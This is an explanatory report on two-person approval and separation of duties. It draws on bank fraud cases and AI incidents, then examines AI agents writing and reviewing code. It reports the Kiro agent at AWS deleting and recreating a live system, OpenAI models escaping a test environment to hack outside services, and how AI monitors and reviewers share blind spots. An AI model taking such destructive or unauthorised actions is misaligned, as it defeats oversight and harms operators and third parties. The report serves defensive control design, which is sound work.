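A trading firm's front office makes the trades. Its back office confirms them with the other party, settles the payments and keeps the records, so it should notice if a trader's reported profit never arrives. Nick Leeson ran both offices at Barings Futures Singapore. *Collapse of Barings*, a history published by Singapore's National Library Board, dates his control of both to his promotion to general manager in June 1993.

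Barings authorised Leeson to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. He was supposed to match each purchase on one exchange with a sale on the other, which would have kept the risk low. Instead, he bet on the direction of Japanese markets and moved his losses into an account meant for trading errors. Since he also ran the back office, he could alter the details of his trades before anyone in London saw them.

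In the summer of 1994, Barings' internal auditors warned of an "excessive concentration of powers" (Los Angeles Times, 1995) and recommended that Leeson give up the back office. Barings failed to act on the recommendation. According to The Independent, the same audit also advised that Barings could stay profitable if it kept Leeson for as long as possible, so managers who wanted to keep their star trader happy could find support in it. Barings was putting off a basic control to protect Leeson's profits, which were fictitious.

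Barings had also failed to divide the task of sending money to Singapore. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, told MPs that London had advanced the funds with no independent check on the requests (Hansard, 1995). Managers thought they were lending to clients, and nobody asked why they had apparently lent more than £300 million against only about £31 million of collateral. If someone in London had needed to match each request to a client's trades before releasing the money, Leeson would have run out of cash much earlier, even with both Singapore offices under his control.

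Splitting Nick Leeson's job in August 1994 would probably have saved Barings, though that depends on how quickly a new head of settlement would have found the losses. At the end of 1994 the losses were just over £200 million, while the bank's recorded capital was about £350 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) suggests that Barings might have survived if it had discovered its true position then. About three-quarters of the £827 million loss built up in the last eight weeks.

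The way the fraud ended also supports the auditors' advice. On 23 February 1995 a settlements clerk on loan from London spotted a discrepancy and asked Leeson about it. Leeson made an excuse, left the office and fled the country that night, and his colleagues found the secret account the next day. But an independent person in the back office doesn't guarantee that a fraud will be uncovered. An auditor had found a discrepancy a month earlier, but Leeson had satisfied the auditors with an invented trade and a doctored payment statement. The subsidiary's external auditors had also judged its controls satisfactory, which Clarke found hard to reconcile with Leeson's two jobs.

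Leeson pleaded guilty to two charges in Singapore and was sentenced to six and a half years in prison. The Board of Banking Supervision's official *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) drew five lessons for managers, including that clear segregation of duties is fundamental to effective control and that they should quickly fix the weaknesses their auditors report. Singapore began to license futures traders and gave its regulator more power to monitor them. The Basle Committee (1998), an international group of bank supervisors, included segregation of duties in its principles for banks' internal controls.

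### Société Générale and the trader who could edit his records

On paper, Société Générale had the separation that Barings lacked. Jérôme Kerviel traded in Paris, and a separate operations division recorded and checked the trades. Even the assistant who entered Kerviel's trades reported to that division. In January 2008 Kerviel still built up a bet of €49 billion on European share indices, although his desk had a market risk limit of €125 million. The bank lost €6.4 billion when it sold the position, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the €1.5 billion he had secretly made in 2007.

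Kerviel hid his bets by recording false trades that seemed to balance the real ones, then cancelling them before anyone was due to confirm them. In *Mission Green* (2008), Société Générale's internal inspectors counted 947 of these false trades and found no sign that he had embezzled money. But he added some of the hidden profits to his official results, which could have earned him a larger bonus.

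The French banking regulator's decision casts doubt on the common claim that the Kerviel case proves separation of duties doesn't stop a determined fraudster. French rules required strict independence between the staff who make trades and the staff who validate them, and the Commission bancaire (2008) found that the bank had broken those rules. Traders on Kerviel's desk had very broad rights to create, change and delete trades in the computer system. The bank had a project to stop traders entering their own trades, but it was not due to cover this desk until 2008. The regulator also found that the assistants lacked the necessary independence in practice, regardless of their formal reporting lines. It reprimanded the bank and fined it €4 million.

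Société Générale had therefore separated its departments without fully separating their permissions. An AI company could make the same mistake if it set up an independent testing team but still let the training engineers edit the team's database of results.

Removing Kerviel's editing rights would have made the fraud much harder, but it might not have stopped it, because staff who were properly independent missed it too. His trades set off 93 alerts, according to *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*. The inspectors concluded that control staff nearly always followed their procedures but seldom looked further. When they asked about an odd trade, Kerviel cancelled it, changed it, or gave a false explanation, sometimes with a forged email. The anomaly then disappeared and they moved on. He also varied his false trades, so different people dealt with different anomalies and nobody added them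 up by trader. An AI company has the same weakness if it doesn't count each engineer's refused requests.

For two and a half months in early 2007, Kerviel's desk had no direct manager, and in March he formally approved the results of his own main trading account. He was also reluctant to take holidays, and a manager raised this with him four times without effect. His false trades needed constant attention, so compulsory leave would have put someone else in charge of them.

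The inspectors suspected collusion as well, because the assistant had entered almost 15 percent of the false trades. RTÉ's *SocGen trader's assistant charged* reports that French judges charged him with complicity in August 2008. They dropped the charge a year later, according to a lawyer quoted in a news report that Transparency International BiH (2009) republished. If the assistant was honest, the case is more worrying for anyone designing an approval system, because Kerviel could have had false trades entered just by giving him instructions that he didn't question.

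The bank finally discovered the fraud when its accounting division was calculating how much capital the bank had to hold in case its trading partners failed to pay. That calculation had a different purpose from the checks on individual trades, and Kerviel could not explain away the result for long.

International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth* reports that the bank afterwards tightened its controls, partly with biometric security. The finance minister, Christine Lagarde, urged banks to strengthen the barriers between their trading, control and settlement staff, and to watch for traders who take no holidays, Finextra reported. France's highest court upheld Kerviel's three-year prison sentence in 2014 but overturned an order to repay the whole €4.9 billion, according to JURIST's *France top court jails ‘rogue trader’ Kerviel, overturns fine* (2014). Another court cut the damages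 to €1 million in 2016. Mediapart quotes that court's finding that weaknesses at the bank had created "a high degree of vulnerability".

### Two unauthorised changes to Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on Musk's social network, X. In February 2025, users who asked Grok about its instructions found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had recently joined from OpenAI. He said the employee had thought the instruction would help and had added it without asking anyone at the company to confirm it. xAI removed it after users complained.

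By this account, one employee could change a live model's instructions alone because xAI did not require two-person approval. A reviewer who shared Babuschkin's view that the line contradicted xAI's values would have rejected it. But a reviewer on the same team might have considered it an improvement, as the employee who wrote it apparently did. A reviewer with no stake in how Grok describes the company's owner would have been a safer choice, though xAI might not have been able to find one.

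At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt that Grok used for its replies on X. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had violated its policies. The company had a review process for prompt changes, but said someone had "circumvented" it.

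xAI has not explained what that means, and the possible explanations call for different remedies:

- An administrator may have had permission to skip the review. xAI would then need to remove that permission or require a second administrator to agree.
- A colleague may have approved the change without reading it. A technical block would not help with that, but an approver from another team might.
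- Someone may have used an emergency override. xAI would then need stricter limits on overrides.
- The rule may have existed only as a policy, with nothing in the software to enforce it.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Readers therefore have to take the company's word that the change was unauthorised. That explanation is plausible, given the hour of the change and how crude the result was, but a company has an obvious reason to prefer it.

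### What xAI promised and what happened in July

xAI promised three remedies after the May change. It would publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. VentureBeat reprinted much of the statement.

xAI kept its first promise, to publish its prompts, within days. The Decoder (2025) reported that they were on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Publication lets outsiders criticise a change, but they can't confirm that the live model receives the published prompt. Publication also happens too late to count as approval, unless xAI publishes each change before installing it.

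Outsiders cannot test xAI's promised checks on employees. xAI could have made testing easier by saying which software enforces the review and who can override it, as Google has done for its own installation check.

In July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code that fed instructions and other text to the model. The update was live for 16 hours and made Grok echo extremist posts by users. The instructions xAI blamed included one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Two days before the posts, xAI had also added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported, and it deleted the line afterwards.

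xAI did not call the July update unauthorised. If the company was keeping its promise by then, at least one other person had reviewed the update and let it through. Two-person approval offers little protection when the author and the reviewer both want a blunter chatbot and neither foresees what it will say. A separate testing team would have had a better chance. It could have run the altered bot on a few hundred recent posts, including some from extremists, and read the replies before any user saw them.

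The 16 hours also cast doubt on the monitoring. Users were posting screenshots of Grok's replies for much of that time, so the problem was not hard to notice. Perhaps the monitoring team saw it but lacked the authority to restore the earlier instructions.

### Stolen documents at Google and xAI

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). The documents described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train and run AI models. Prosecutors said that within weeks of starting to copy the files, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer at a Chinese AI start-up. By early 2023 he was founding his own company in China.

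Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets and later added more charges. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, according to SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026). Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to 10. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that the judge let him remain free until sentencing. California Insider reported after the verdict that the court had not yet set a sentencing date.

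The two-person approval that Anthropic and OpenAI use for model weights would not have covered the documents Ding took. Engineers read technical documents all day, and a colleague who had to approve each one would soon stop checking them. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a Justice Department official said Ding had abused his "privileged access". Least privilege might have reduced what he could take, if some of the 2,000 pages were about systems he didn't work on.

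Limits on the speed of outgoing data would not have helped either. If each page took up 100 kilobytes, the whole collection would come to 200 megabytes. Sending that at 10 megabits per second would take less than three minutes, while a large model's weights would take weeks. A list of approved destinations could also have failed, because Ding's private account was on a cloud service his employer ran.

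A second person's approval would have been most useful at the point where the documents left Google's network. Employees rarely have a good reason to move confidential files to a private account, so a company can block such transfers and require the security team to approve exceptions. The rule would affect few honest employees. Google could also have had someone outside Ding's team review the logs, and a year of uploads would have given that person many chances to catch him. Google has said little in public about what it changed.

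The case against Xuechen Li, one of xAI's first engineers, is less settled. xAI sued him in August 2025, alleging that he had taken secrets about Grok to bring to a new job at OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) summarises the complaint. xAI claims that Li sold about $7 million of company shares, resigned three days later, and then admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets and tried to hide it.

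xAI, which now belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX, also sued OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and again in June, the second time for good. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports her finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information, or that its engineers knew he might have revealed any. The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not settle whether Li took anything from xAI.

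If xAI's account is right, Li could copy valuable files without anyone else's consent, and two-person approval would have been as hard to apply as in Ding's case. Early employees are a particular problem because they often collect broad permissions while a company is small and keep them as it grows. A company could review those permissions once a year. Its security team could also check what departing engineers have recently copied, though an engineer who resigns without notice leaves very little time to do this before their last day.

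### Access to Mythos Preview through a contractor

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company withheld it from general release. Selected organisations could use it for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

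The group reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's outside contractors (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The Next Web reported that the contractor's employee appeared to have helped the group, at least in part.

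Nobody has reported that the group copied the model's weights, so Anthropic's two-person approval for access to weights was probably irrelevant. The group only used the model, as an authorised tester would, but that was still a failure of the restricted release. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), by California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, describes Project Glasswing as managing the risk of misuse by restricting the model to secure partner and vendor environments. The group reportedly needed only one contractor's login to get around part of that restriction.

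Having a colleague approve every session would be impractical for a contractor who tests models all day. Requiring someone at Anthropic, rather than at the vendor, to approve each new device or user would be easier. Someone who borrowed a login would then also need a device that Anthropic had approved. Anthropic already has a similar rule for its own staff's access to weights, so extending it to vendors who use its most dangerous models would be a modest step. The approval rule would not stop a contractor from letting friends use his own machine.

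A reviewer at Anthropic might have caught the group sooner by checking the logs. Testers and hobbyists probably ask a model different questions, and the reviewer could have asked the contractor to explain the difference. The group had about two weeks before the story became public. Anthropic has not said when it first noticed the activity, and its April statement announced an investigation but promised no particular remedy.

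### How these cases came to light

Users noticed the Grok changes because Grok posts its answers in public, and journalists learned of the Mythos Preview access because someone showed it to them. A thief who copies model weights and runs them privately leaves no such trace outside the company. Known cases at AI companies will therefore tend to be embarrassing incidents that outsiders could see, and the lack of a well-documented weight theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Cases in which an approver refused a bad request become public even less often, because the company has no failure to apologise for.

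The quality of the accounts also varies a great deal.

| Case | Main public account | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Barings | Official inquiry | Leeson's motives, and whether he acted alone |
| Société Générale | The bank's inspectors and its regulator | How much the assistant understood |
| Grok, May 2025 | xAI's statement | Who made the change, and how they avoided review |
| Ding | Criminal trial | Why a year of uploads did not stop sooner |
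| Li | xAI's complaint | Whether the allegations are true |
| Mythos Preview | Press reports and Anthropic's statement | Whether the contractor shared the login knowingly |

Even the best of these accounts has gaps. The Barings inquiry could not obtain all the documents it sought from Singapore, and Leeson declined to co-operate. Société Générale's inspectors could not question the assistant because of the criminal investigation. The bank was also seeking billions from Kerviel, so it had a financial interest in showing that he had acted alone.

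A single well-documented case can disprove a general claim. The Société Générale fraud refutes the claim that separate departments are sufficient to prevent fraud, because the bank had them. It can't show how often such frauds happen, or how many the same departments prevented at other banks. Claims about what a missing control would have stopped are weaker still, since they require a guess about how people would have behaved. The claim about Barings is the strongest of these, because an independent clerk did eventually look and Leeson was gone within hours.

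The inquiry report on Barings ran to 350 pages, while xAI explained the May 2025 prompt change in a short post on X. xAI could have said which permission the person used, whether anyone approved the change and how long the company took to notice it, without naming an employee or helping an attacker much. Other AI companies could then have checked whether their own prompts had the same weakness.

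## Evidence on AI agents as doers and reviewers

AI agents now write most of the code at some leading AI companies and do part of the reviewing. An engineer who directs several agents could have one write a change, another approve it and a third install it, so one person would control every step. If all three agents run on the same model, they may also miss the same faults. Tests of models' mistakes suggest that a second model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer. Amazon has reportedly had an outage in which an agent used an engineer's access and nobody else had to approve what it did.

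### How much agents write and review

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its production software in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) adds that the figure was 50 percent the previous autumn.

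Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that these shares are a weak measure of automation because nobody knows how to convert them into time saved. They are even less useful for determining who checks the code. Google's engineers approve it, but it is unclear from Pichai's figure whether an engineer may approve code her own agent wrote.

Reviewers also have far more code to check. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he had submitted 27 changes one day and 22 the next, all written by Claude (Fortune, 2026). A colleague who spent eight hours reviewing only those 27 changes would have had less than 18 minutes for each, on average.

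AI companies have responded by having models do some of the reviewing. In May 2025, Anthropic described a limited role for Claude, which included rechecking minor updates to changes that had already passed review. OpenAI's access tool also used GPT-4 in a limited way in 2024, to suggest narrower access roles while people made the decision. By October 2026, the Claude Code team had reported a change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Repeated rounds let an agent fix each fault the reviewer finds, but they also create more chances for a bad change to be approved by mistake, just as an engineer can keep resubmitting a request until an inattentive approver signs it.

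Anthropic's automated reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai outages when the company tested it on them, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written*. All those bugs had got past whatever checks Anthropic used at the time, so the result is some evidence that the reviewer adds useful protection. But it missed the rest, and the result doesn't show how many sound changes it would have flagged.

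Outside the AI companies, agents often check their own work. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Forty-seven percent said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written, and only 14 percent had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, and the answers don't show how often a person also read the code.

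### Do two models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| | First set of questions | Second set of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
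| Same wrong answer, if models chose at random | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, as measured | 60% | 42% |

After allowing for other differences, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. A company that replaces both its writing model and its reviewing model with more accurate ones will probably have fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be common to both models.

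Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges. A judge answered each question itself and marked another model right if their answers matched, so it passed every wrong answer they shared. Suppose a judge fails half the questions that another model gets wrong, and the two give the same answer 60 percent of the time when both are wrong. The judge would pass 30 percent of the other model's wrong answers, compared with about 17 percent if they chose their wrong answers at random.

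Models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family. Kim and colleagues connect this with earlier studies of models that favour their own output, including one by Panickssery and colleagues in 2024. In this test, however, sharing a related model's mistakes is enough to make a judge overrate it, even if the judge doesn't favour related models.

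More recent models have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

Those results do suggest that a company using several AI reviewers should send a change to a person when any of them objects, instead of counting votes. The majority of the 15 models was wrong on 15.7 percent of the questions, but all 15 were wrong on only 1.6 percent. So in about nine-tenths of the majority's mistakes, at least one model disagreed and was correct. With this approach, people will have to look at many false alarms.

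No voting rule can pick the right answer when every model is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all of them got wrong. On one of the 160, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer. Some of these cases may be mistakes in the answer key, which would make the models' errors look more alike than they are.

### Two reviewers with shared blind spots

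Multiple-choice results are only a rough guide to how well models review code, because a reviewer has to notice faults that nobody has pointed out. These studies also did not measure how often one model misses a fault that another has already missed. An example with invented figures shows why that rate matters.

Suppose agents write 1,000 bad changes in a year, and an AI reviewer misses 10 percent of them. The 100 that it misses go to a second reviewer.

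| Second reviewer | Share of all bad changes it misses | Share of the first reviewer's 100 misses that it also misses | Bad changes that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the first, with independent misses | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| A different model with some of the same blind spots | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| The same model again | 10% | 90% | 90 |
| A less careful person with independent misses | 30% | 30% | 30 |

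The person in the last row, when tested alone, is three times as likely to miss a fault as either model. As a second reviewer, she still lets through fewer bad changes than the different model, because she misses different ones from the first reviewer. She would have to miss half of all bad changes before the different model became the better choice.

The example makes her review look more effective than it would be, because subtle faults are hard for both people and models to catch, so her misses won't be fully independent of the model's. She may also check less carefully once she sees that the model has approved a change, much as the crews in the flight simulation followed a faulty aid. A company could reduce that risk by hiding the model's verdict until she has recorded her own.

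Shared blind spots help a deliberate attacker more than these figures suggest. An engineer who finds a way to write a harmful change that the reviewing model passes can reuse that method, and a second copy of the model will probably pass the change too.

### An agent with an engineer's access at Amazon

In December 2025 a service run by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, was interrupted for 13 hours. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to the system, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, The Decoder's summary of the report, says that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that the engineers involved didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

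Amazon blamed user error and "misconfigured access controls" rather than AI. It said the outage affected one service, used to track cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Kiro requests authorisation before acting by default, but the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change.

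These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A person with that role could have deleted the same system, so this was a failure of least privilege whoever made the change. But an agent can make an overly broad role more dangerous, because in looking for a quick repair it may try anything the role allows, including permissions that an engineer might never use because she doesn't know she has them.

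Amazon then introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Stack noted that the company did not say who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers access by agents. If a peer approves an engineer's access for the afternoon and she passes it on to an agent, the agent gets access that the peer probably meant only for her.

The Financial Times reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

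### The shopping site's outages

Amazon's shopping site had outages in March 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

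Amazon reportedly tightened approval for code changes more generally. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" that required two people to review each change to about 335 critical systems. This is compatible with Amazon's denial if the rule applied whether or not the engineer had used AI. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, called the measures "controlled friction" and, according to Fortune (2026), acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

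The worst of these outages is a reason for approval rules to cover people's work as well as agents'. NDTV reports that Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March that Q partly triggered. It lost 6.3 million in another on 5 March, after someone installed a change without following the formal documentation and approval process. NDTV does not connect that change with AI. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* says that in some of Amazon's failures, the rule requiring two people to authorise a change was missing or bypassed.

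### OpenAI's limits on its research systems

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. The following month OpenAI announced stricter controls on its research systems, though it told reporters that they were not a direct reaction to that incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI had also found that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical hacking abilities.

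OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the main limits:

- Code written by a model must run in a more strongly isolated environment.
- Breaking into one program or supporting service should not be enough, by itself, to reach the internet or another internal network without authorisation.
- The research systems have fewer standing privileges, and OpenAI has removed shared services that an attacker might exploit.
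- Automated monitors watch training and testing that involve tools, and pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators.

The second limit applies the two-key principle to machines. The others mostly apply least privilege and monitoring, and OpenAI does not mention two-person approval. For the most serious alerts, however, the system notifies safety, security and research staff together, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A research team that wants to finish an experiment therefore can't quietly ignore the warning.

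OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the models being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI says the security work also brought "great cost and delays". The company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and in mid-August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

Twenty percent is a large overhead, but no human team could read everything that thousands of agents do. The greater weakness is that the monitors are AI systems too. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If a monitor and the model it watches come from the same family, Kim and colleagues' results suggest that they will share more mistakes than two unrelated models would.

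### Counting agents as part of the person who directs them

One remedy is to give every agent its own account. The company can then limit the agent to the permissions its task needs, and the logs will show whether the engineer or her agent acted. At AWS, a separate account without the power to delete live systems would probably have prevented the December outage.

Giving agents separate accounts can also create a loophole. Many code repositories stop people from approving their own changes. But if an agent submits a change under its own name, the system may treat the engineer who told it what to write as a different person and accept her approval. The record then shows an author and an approver, even though only one human was involved.

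To close the loophole, the company can count an agent's permissions as belonging to whoever directs it. If person x directs agents a₁ to aₘ, the check for a k-person policy should use everything that they can do between them:

power(x) = perms(x) ∪ perms(a₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(aₘ)

Suppose an engineer can change training data, and she directs one agent that records test results and another that installs models. Each account looks harmless on its own, but together they give her three of the four permissions needed to release an altered model. She then needs only an approver who doesn't read what they're approving. The company should therefore count her agents' permissions as hers, along with those of any agents they start. If a team shares an agent, the company should treat everyone who can change its instructions as directing it.

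Neither an engineer nor her agents may approve work those agents did. Another team's agent can review the work, but it counts as a second person only if someone on that team controls its instructions and answers for its decisions.

Using different models for writing and reviewing should also help, though probably not by much, since switching to another company's model had only a small effect in Kim and colleagues' data. This is also awkward for an AI company, which would have to show its security code to a competitor's model or run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. Ordinary automated tests are a useful addition because they don't share a model's reasoning patterns, though they do share its mistakes if the same agent wrote both the code and the tests.

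### Where to spend human attention

Agents produce too many changes for a person to approve every one, though that would be the simplest rule. Suppose ten engineers each submit 25 changes a day, close to Cherny's rate. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, reviewing all 250 changes would take 62.5 of the team's 80 working hours each day. If ten of the changes, or 4 percent, are system-wide operations such as editing the system prompt or installing a model, someone on another team could review each of those for half an hour, which would take five hours in total.

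Data from real companies suggest that reviewers are under considerable pressure. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made engineers more productive, but not all of the gain reached the finished software, because review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This is mildly reassuring, since reviewers who had stopped reading the changes would presumably have become faster. The data don't show whether reviewers caught a larger or smaller share of the faults.

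*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports a more pessimistic view from an Amazon security engineer, who says human approval breaks down under repetition because people are "not terribly consistent". This is a good argument against asking for hundreds of approvals a day, but a much weaker one against asking for ten, if the approver has time to read each request and a real chance of finding something wrong.

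Neither the engineer nor her agent should decide which changes a person reviews. Code ownership rules can determine some of these, but the software should also count related changes together, since an agent can easily split one large edit into twenty small ones.

For changes that only models review, the company can use the same planted-fault test as for human approvers. If it also records how many faults get past all the models, it can replace the invented shares in the earlier table with real ones. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that companies report similar figures to regulators for their AI monitors, including how often the monitors raise false alarms. It also recommends reporting how much model-written code goes into live systems without human review, and whether agents can increase their own access. If they can, the company can't rely on any of the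 other limits on their permissions.
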